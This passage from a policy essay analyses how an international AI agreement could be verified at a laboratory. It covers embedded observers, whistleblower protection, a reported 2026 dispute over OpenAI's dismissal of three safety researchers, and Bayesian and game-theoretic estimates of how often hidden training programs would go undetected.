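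Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect an honest researcher from harassment or recruitment by a rival's spies, but it would also put an official from the suspected government in the room, as Iraq often did. A lawyer the researcher chooses would be a better safeguard, though in a closed state even the lawyer may report to the government.

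Lie detectors are unlikely to solve this problem soon. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but the US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that scientists had not shown these tests to be reliable for screening. In the council's example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail almost 1,600 innocent people. Scher thinks a weak signal could still prompt further investigation. That is reasonable when there are a few suspects, but not when screening a whole profession.

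Scher also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no restricted research is active or planned. The people running a disciplined hidden program would find five employees willing to lie. But if only a few managers at a company know about the program, the request might lead an honest employee to ask questions before signing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

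A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for employees to judge which contacts with outsiders are safe. In September 2026 the company's security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Security officers found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

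KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them link the decision to their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Korbak, who was the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, says the only reason the company gave was the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, although she had asked it to remove her access almost a year earlier and had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

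OpenAI says the three more than once broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters.

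Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published details of the alleged violations. The company had reason to worry about security. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions the earlier arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But even a justified investigation can frighten employees who have done nothing wrong. Balesni said on X that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC, 2026). Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have a grievance against the company, so their accounts of the mood there call for some caution.

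In their open letter, the three fired researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, considers this a key early test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that 20 House Democrats later wrote to Altman, on October 29. They asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to say by November 13 whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

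### The observer as a trusted contact

An embedded observer could give employees a contact they already know. Most people at Alder would not know how to reach an international intake office or whether to trust it. If they have eaten lunch near the observer for a year, they can at least judge whether that person is careful. The observer need not handle the report and could just explain how to reach the office from a private device or while abroad.

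Although the observer never meets the third team, people at headquarters may know about it. An accountant may have approved the payment to the other company, and an engineer may have a friend who moved to the second city. Someone who joins the hidden team from headquarters will have met the observer before leaving. The observer could learn about the other site from these people without having to detect its chips or power supply.

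To protect whistleblowers, the observer should routinely hold private conversations with many employees. If the observer meets 60 randomly chosen people a month for half an hour each, Alder cannot easily tell which one mentioned the second city, whereas it would know whom to suspect if only one employee asked for a meeting all year. OpenAI's restrictions on whom its assessors may talk to would defeat this protection.

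Anthropic has a rule that is easier to follow: employees should share information with METR unless it falls into one of a few excluded categories. A treaty could use a similar rule and let anyone report a suspected violation, even if the report contains a trade secret. This exception matters more than any of the exclusions. The treaty should also treat retaliation for such a report as a violation.

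Alder can still defeat all of this by monitoring its staff. Door records show who was near the observer's office, cameras show who stayed behind after a meeting, and a phone search can reveal other contact. Some measures meant to help the verifier would add to the problem. Scher's catalog includes monitoring software on work devices and secure workplaces where researchers may not bring personal phones. Either could make secret research at Alder harder, but if Alder controls the records, it can also use them to find a whistleblower. To prevent this, inspectors would have to control the records and leave out any contact between employees and observers.

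The host may also test the observer by sending a loyal employee with a false story and watching what happens. If inspectors visited an empty warehouse a few days later, the host would learn how quickly reports travel, and the channel would lose credibility with everyone else. The observer should therefore pass on every report without visibly reacting, and the intake office should check each report's details before anyone visits.

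A government can control its researchers more tightly than a company can, by following them home, reading their private messages and refusing to let them travel. Someone on a hidden team who is watched this closely would be unwise to approach the observer. Their best chance to report the program might be a rare trip abroad, as it was for Pasechnik, and it would help if they already knew whom to call.

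## How much each measure changes the odds

A verifier might have observers at Alder's headquarters, a chip register, satellite pictures and an office that takes reports from insiders, and hear nothing alarming from any of them for a year. How far it should trust that silence depends on how likely a violation seemed beforehand and how often each measure would have missed one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, combines the two:

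probability of a violation after a clean report = qm ÷ (qm + 1 − q)

Here q is the probability of a violation before the report and m is the miss rate. This version of the formula assumes there are no false alarms. Nobody has measured q or m for an AI agreement, so every input below is illustrative. The results show which assumptions matter most, but they don't estimate how safe a real agreement would be.

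### What a clean report is worth

If 200 of 1,000 laboratories like Alder misuse their research exemption at headquarters and observers miss 20% of this misuse, the observers will give clean reports to 40 cheats and 800 honest laboratories. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a laboratory is a cheat from 20% to 4.8% (40 in 840).

If the 200 cheats run hidden programs in other cities, and observers at headquarters miss 190 of them (95%), those 190 get clean reports along with the 800 honest laboratories. A clean report then lowers the risk that a laboratory is cheating only from 20% to 19.2%.

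More time would help if each year gave the observers an independent 5% chance of noticing something. Ten clean years would then lower the risk to 13%. But if the two sites have no contact, extra years don't help.

### When measures fail together

A hidden program has to obtain chips, house and power them, and find people to run them. Suppose chip tracking misses 50% of hidden programs, searches by satellite and through electricity records miss 50%, and whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence together miss 40%. If all these misses are independent of one another and of the observers' misses, the joint miss rate is their product:

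0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.095

The risk of a hidden program then falls from 20% to 2.3%.

Listner, Canty and colleagues apply the same product rule to nuclear weapons in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. Their model builds on acquisition path analysis, in which analysts map every plausible sequence of steps by which a country could get material for a bomb. For each path, the model multiplies the chances that each measure misses each step. A regime can therefore be better than its weakest part, because a cheat who chooses the path with the poorest detection still has to complete every step on it, and each step gives the verifier another chance to detect the cheating.

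For AI, though, the measures are unlikely to miss programs independently. A team of 20 loyal people with 500 smuggled chips could escape all the measures for related reasons. It bought the chips before tracking began, its site is too small to stand out in a satellite picture, and it has few insiders who might talk. In the worst case, every program that the insider channels miss also escapes everything else. The joint miss rate is then 40%, and the risk after a clean year is 9.1%, about four times as high as with independent misses. The risk cannot be higher with these inputs, because the insider channels alone catch 60% of programs.

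The truth is probably somewhere in between. The table below keeps each measure's miss rate the same but assumes that some share of hidden programs escapes every measure and that misses are independent for the rest.

| Share of hidden programs that escape everything | Joint miss rate | Risk after a clean year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 16% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 23% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 40% | 9.1% |

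If 20% of hidden programs escape everything, a fifth measure that catches half of the other 80% lowers the risk only from 5.4% to 5.1%. A measure that catches half of the programs that now escape, and no others, lowers it to 3.1%. Harack and colleagues accordingly advise combining tools that make up for one another's weaknesses. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as largely independent, but whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence from human sources all fail if insiders stay loyal. Baker and colleagues also say a verifier might consider 90% confidence sufficient. With these inputs, the verifier would exceed that level even in the worst case, but by less than one percentage point.

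### Where the miss rates could come from

Inspectors can calculate miss rates fairly well for declared nuclear facilities, and Listner and colleagues put the rate at 10% when all the usual measures are in place. They call the same calculation for undeclared facilities an unsolved task. A hidden plant could be anywhere in a country, and nobody knows in advance which clue would reveal it. They still propose four ways to estimate the rate, but each has a serious problem.

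The simplest way to estimate the odds of detection is to start with declared facilities, where inspectors have a 10% chance of missing a violation and a 90% chance of detecting it, and scale the 90% by the share of measures in use. An inspectorate using half of its measures would then have a 45% chance of detection. There is hardly any way to check this estimate. Another way is to divide the number of past violations that inspectors missed by the total number of violations. There are few cases to count, and the count leaves out programs that nobody ever discovered, so the miss rate looks too low.

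Analysts could also list the signs each kind of violation tends to produce and apply Bayes' rule to the signs they see. This requires a prior probability for each country. Using the same prior for all countries avoids discrimination but, as Listner and colleagues admit, hardly reflects reality. The last proposal is to estimate the errors in each of the five stages of intelligence work, from planning the collection to passing on the results. If each stage independently fails one time in ten, the whole process misses 41% of violations (1 − 0.9^5).

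The IAEA appears to avoid the problem by setting targets for effort. According to *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, the agency's presentations suggest that its targets for undeclared work would specify how often it carries out certain analyses and, where possible, visits. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues describe Pathfinder, software the agency developed to apply such targets consistently to each step of a path. An AI verifier could set such targets too, but they would not establish how many hidden programs the effort would find.

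Formal models also rely on guesswork. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) models an arms inspection, starting from the question "Is the Host cheating?" and adding the inspecting country's beliefs about how the host would cheat. It acknowledges that some of its probabilities are somewhat arbitrary. The calculation for Alder has the same weakness. If the prior risk could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, and the joint miss rate anywhere from 9.5% to 40%, the risk after a clean year could be anywhere from 0.5% to 21%.

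### What false alarms do

Real measures sometimes raise suspicion about an honest party. If a is the probability that they do, then:

probability of a violation after an alarm = q(1 − m) ÷ (q(1 − m) + (1 − q)a)

Honest laboratories also have sudden resignations and puzzling invoices. If an observer raises the alarm about 5% of hidden programs and 5% of honest laboratories, the risk of a hidden program stays at 20% after either an alarm or a clean report.

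Adding measures increases false alarms. If four measures each wrongly flag 5% of honest laboratories, independently of one another, about 19% of those laboratories will trigger at least one alarm in the period. An alarm then means a 55% chance of a hidden program, provided the misses are also independent. If the prior risk was only 2%, the chance is 9%, and ten out of eleven alarms are false. The verifier therefore needs quick and cheap ways to follow up an alarm before anyone makes a public accusation.

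Inspectors could also raise the alarm less readily, but a cheat can take advantage of that. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) examines a plan to monitor reactors by the antineutrinos they emit, in which inspectors have to keep false alarms below 5%. The inspected party can choose an arrangement that forces inspectors to set the alarm threshold as high as possible, which lowers their chance of detecting a diversion.

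Alder could do something similar with its computing accounts. Suppose its honest accounts are typically off by 0.2 million chip-hours a month, and the errors follow a bell curve. The verifier must ignore any gap below about 0.33 million to avoid accusing an honest laboratory in more than 5% of months. It would then have an 80% chance of noticing a secret job of 0.5 million chip-hours. If Alder doubles the typical error by keeping careless records and letting more runs crash, the threshold also doubles, and the chance of noticing the same job falls to 35%.

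### Where the cheating moves

The calculations so far treat the prior risk as fixed, but a party that sees observers arrive can change its plans. Economists and mathematicians study such situations as inspection games, in which an inspector decides where and when to check and an inspectee decides whether to break the rules. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), these games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides do best by acting partly at random. An inspectee who knows when the next check is coming can cheat before it. In one version, the inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover, and the inspectee can count the visits. Permanent observers leave no gaps between checks, but everyone knows where they are.

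Suppose the risk of misuse on site is 10%, the risk of a hidden program is also 10%, and no party does both. Observers then move into headquarters. Half of the parties that would have cheated there give up, and the other half set up hidden programs. The risk on site falls to zero and the hidden risk rises to 15%, so the total falls from 20% to 15%, entirely because the observers deterred some cheating. A clean report then lowers the hidden risk only to about 14%. If all of the on-site cheats had switched to hidden programs, the observers would only have made the cheating harder to find.

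*Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (2023) analyzes how to search when the hider prefers the places where a violation is most likely to go undetected. The searcher should make that chance equal everywhere, which means looking most often where each search is least likely to succeed. Suppose a team of inspectors has an 80% chance of finding a violation when it searches a declared site and a 20% chance when it searches for a hidden site. If the team spends all its time at the declared site, a cheat will go elsewhere and face no risk. If it spends 20% of its time there and 80% searching elsewhere, the cheat faces a 16% chance of discovery either way.

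The analogy is imperfect because the hider in this kind of game always hides something, whereas Alder may decide not to cheat, and because a verifier has no list of possible hidden sites to divide its time among. But the game is a useful warning against spending most of the budget on observers just because they work well where they are posted. Ward and Schneider (2016), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, model the narrower choice of how to divide a limited budget within and among nuclear fuel facilities, and they simulate diversion and misuse at an enrichment plant. A similar model could help place observers and instruments at Alder's headquarters, but it would have to include undeclared sites to show how much to spend on finding the third team.

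Listner and colleagues do include compliance as an option. In their model, a state weighs what it would gain from undetected cheating against what it would lose if caught. Leaving out false alarms, cheating does not pay if:

loss if caught ÷ gain if not caught > m ÷ (1 − m)

If Alder's government expects the verifier to miss 95% of hidden programs, the loss would have to be 19 times the gain to deter it. At a miss rate of 40%, the loss could be as small as two-thirds of the gain, and at 9.5% about a tenth. Better detection therefore helps more than the Bayesian calculation suggests, because it can also lower the prior risk. In the model, difficult, slow or expensive paths are less attractive, so observers help somewhat when they leave a party only those paths. False alarms weaken deterrence, because compliance is worth less to a party that expects to be accused anyway.

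The model assumes that the state knows the miss rates and compares the payoffs calmly. A leader who believes that a rival is about to build a decisive AI system may accept almost any penalty, and in that case even good detection would provide a warning but not prevent the program.

An agreement can also leave a lawful path open. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) extends acquisition path analysis to countries that already have nuclear weapons. When a treaty permits an activity, the model sets the chance of detecting it at zero, because nobody needs to monitor it. A country that may lawfully make bomb material in military plants has no reason to divert it from civilian ones, so the civilian plants might not need inspectors. By the same reasoning, if an AI agreement exempted military laboratories, the government could lawfully do the research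 there and would have no need to cheat at Alder, where the observers are.

Allen and colleagues also report on a 2014 workshop exercise about an imagined treaty that let each side deploy 500 warheads. In one example of cheating, a country loaded declared reserve warheads onto declared reserve aircraft and raised its deployed total to 660. Both the warheads and the aircraft were legal as long as they stayed in reserve. Similarly, an exempt AI laboratory may lawfully have the chips, the staff and a capable model, and could begin a prohibited training run within days. Observers are well placed to see such a run begin. This path may appeal to a party in a hurry, but a patient one may prefer to build a hidden site slowly, so the verifier has to plan for both.

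### Which measure covers which gap

The table rates each measure against the four subgoals. The ratings are rough judgments and assume that each measure has the access and equipment it needs.

| Measure | 1A: declared work is as described | 1B: declared work follows the rules | 2A: no unreported use of known data centers | 2B: no hidden data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded observers | Good | Good | Some help | Very little |
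| Compute accounting | Good | Little | Good, if the instruments prove reliable | None |
| Review of training code | Some help | Good | Little | Little, unless hidden methods reach a declared cluster |
| Chip tracking | None | None | Some help, by confirming which chips are present | Good for chips made after tracking begins |
| Satellites and electricity records | None | None | Little | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |
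| Challenge inspections | Little | Little | Some help | Good, once someone supplies an address |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Some help | Some help | Some help | Some help at any size |

Each "good" in the last column holds only under a certain condition, and a small team with old chips and a secret location meets none of these conditions. The measures that could still expose such a team depend on people, and they are also the only ones that help with all four subgoals.

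Proposals for AI agreements focus more on declared sites than on hidden ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals by the problem each one addresses. Seven proposals include on-site inspectors, which the paper lists as a way to prevent violations on monitored chips rather than to find hidden ones. Only five protect whistleblowers. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computing power is the first task to become impractical as violations require fewer chips.

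### Two views of joint staffing

A skeptic could argue from these figures that joint staffing is worth little without the other measures. An advocate could reply that joint staffing makes the other measures work, because observers explain anomalies and get to know insiders.

We can test the skeptic's claim with the earlier figures of a 10% risk of misuse on site and a 10% risk of a hidden program, assuming for now that no cheater switches from one to the other. The observers miss 20% of misuse on site and 95% of hidden programs. The other measures together miss 40% of hidden programs, but 90% of misuse on site because a mislabeled project passes most of their checks. The observers also miss every hidden program that the other measures miss, so adding observers leaves the hidden miss rate at 40%.

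| Measures that found nothing | Misuse on site | Hidden program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in place | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Observers only | 2.2% | 10.4% | 12.6% |
| Other measures only | 9.7% | 4.3% | 14.0% |
| All measures | 2.1% | 4.7% | 6.8% |

With these inputs, observers alone reduce the total risk slightly more than all the other measures do, because they are good at finding misuse on site and the other measures leave almost all of that risk in place. The skeptic is right about hidden programs, though. Their share of the probability even rises a little, because observers make misuse on site less likely.

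If cheats can move their work to avoid detection, the risk stays at about 14% with observers alone, which strengthens the skeptic's case against relying only on them. But the same assumption weakens the case for leaving observers out. If chip tracking and whistleblowers make a hidden site dangerous, a party that still wants to cheat has more reason to disguise the work as safety research at an exempt laboratory. The verifier would then need someone at the laboratory who can recognize that the work is mislabeled.

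The advocate has a strong case that observers can help explain anomalies at declared sites. If an observer can establish which gaps in Alder's accounts came from crashed runs, the typical unexplained error might fall from 0.4 million chip-hours a month to 0.2 million. That would raise the chance of noticing the secret job of 0.5 million from 35% to 80%, with no more false alarms. The observer would have to confirm each explanation independently, because otherwise Alder could pass off the secret job as crashed runs.

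The benefit is harder to establish for hidden sites. Baker divides the IAEA's search for undeclared nuclear facilities into finding signs that one may exist and resolving the suspicion. Tips from intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable for finding signs, and inspectors mainly help resolve suspicions. The agency has very limited means of doing this in countries that have accepted only its basic safeguards, and it does not report that those countries have no undeclared facilities. Inspectors' presence at declared facilities is not enough to support that conclusion, but it can start an investigation, as the samples from Yongbyon did in 1992.

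The advocate's point about insiders could matter more, but there is less evidence for it. Suppose people talk more readily to an observer they know and trust, so that the insider channels miss 30% of hidden programs instead of 40%. In the worst case, where those channels alone determine the joint miss rate, the risk of a hidden program after a clean year falls from 9.1% to 7.0%. That lowers the odds by about a quarter, whereas the observer's own 5% chance of noticing the program would lower them by only a twentieth.

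Nobody has shown that observers have this effect. The programs that remain undetected in the worst case are also those whose staff are least likely to know the observer. If the third team recruited all its members from a military institute, none of them would have met anyone at Alder's headquarters, and the miss rate would stay at 40%.
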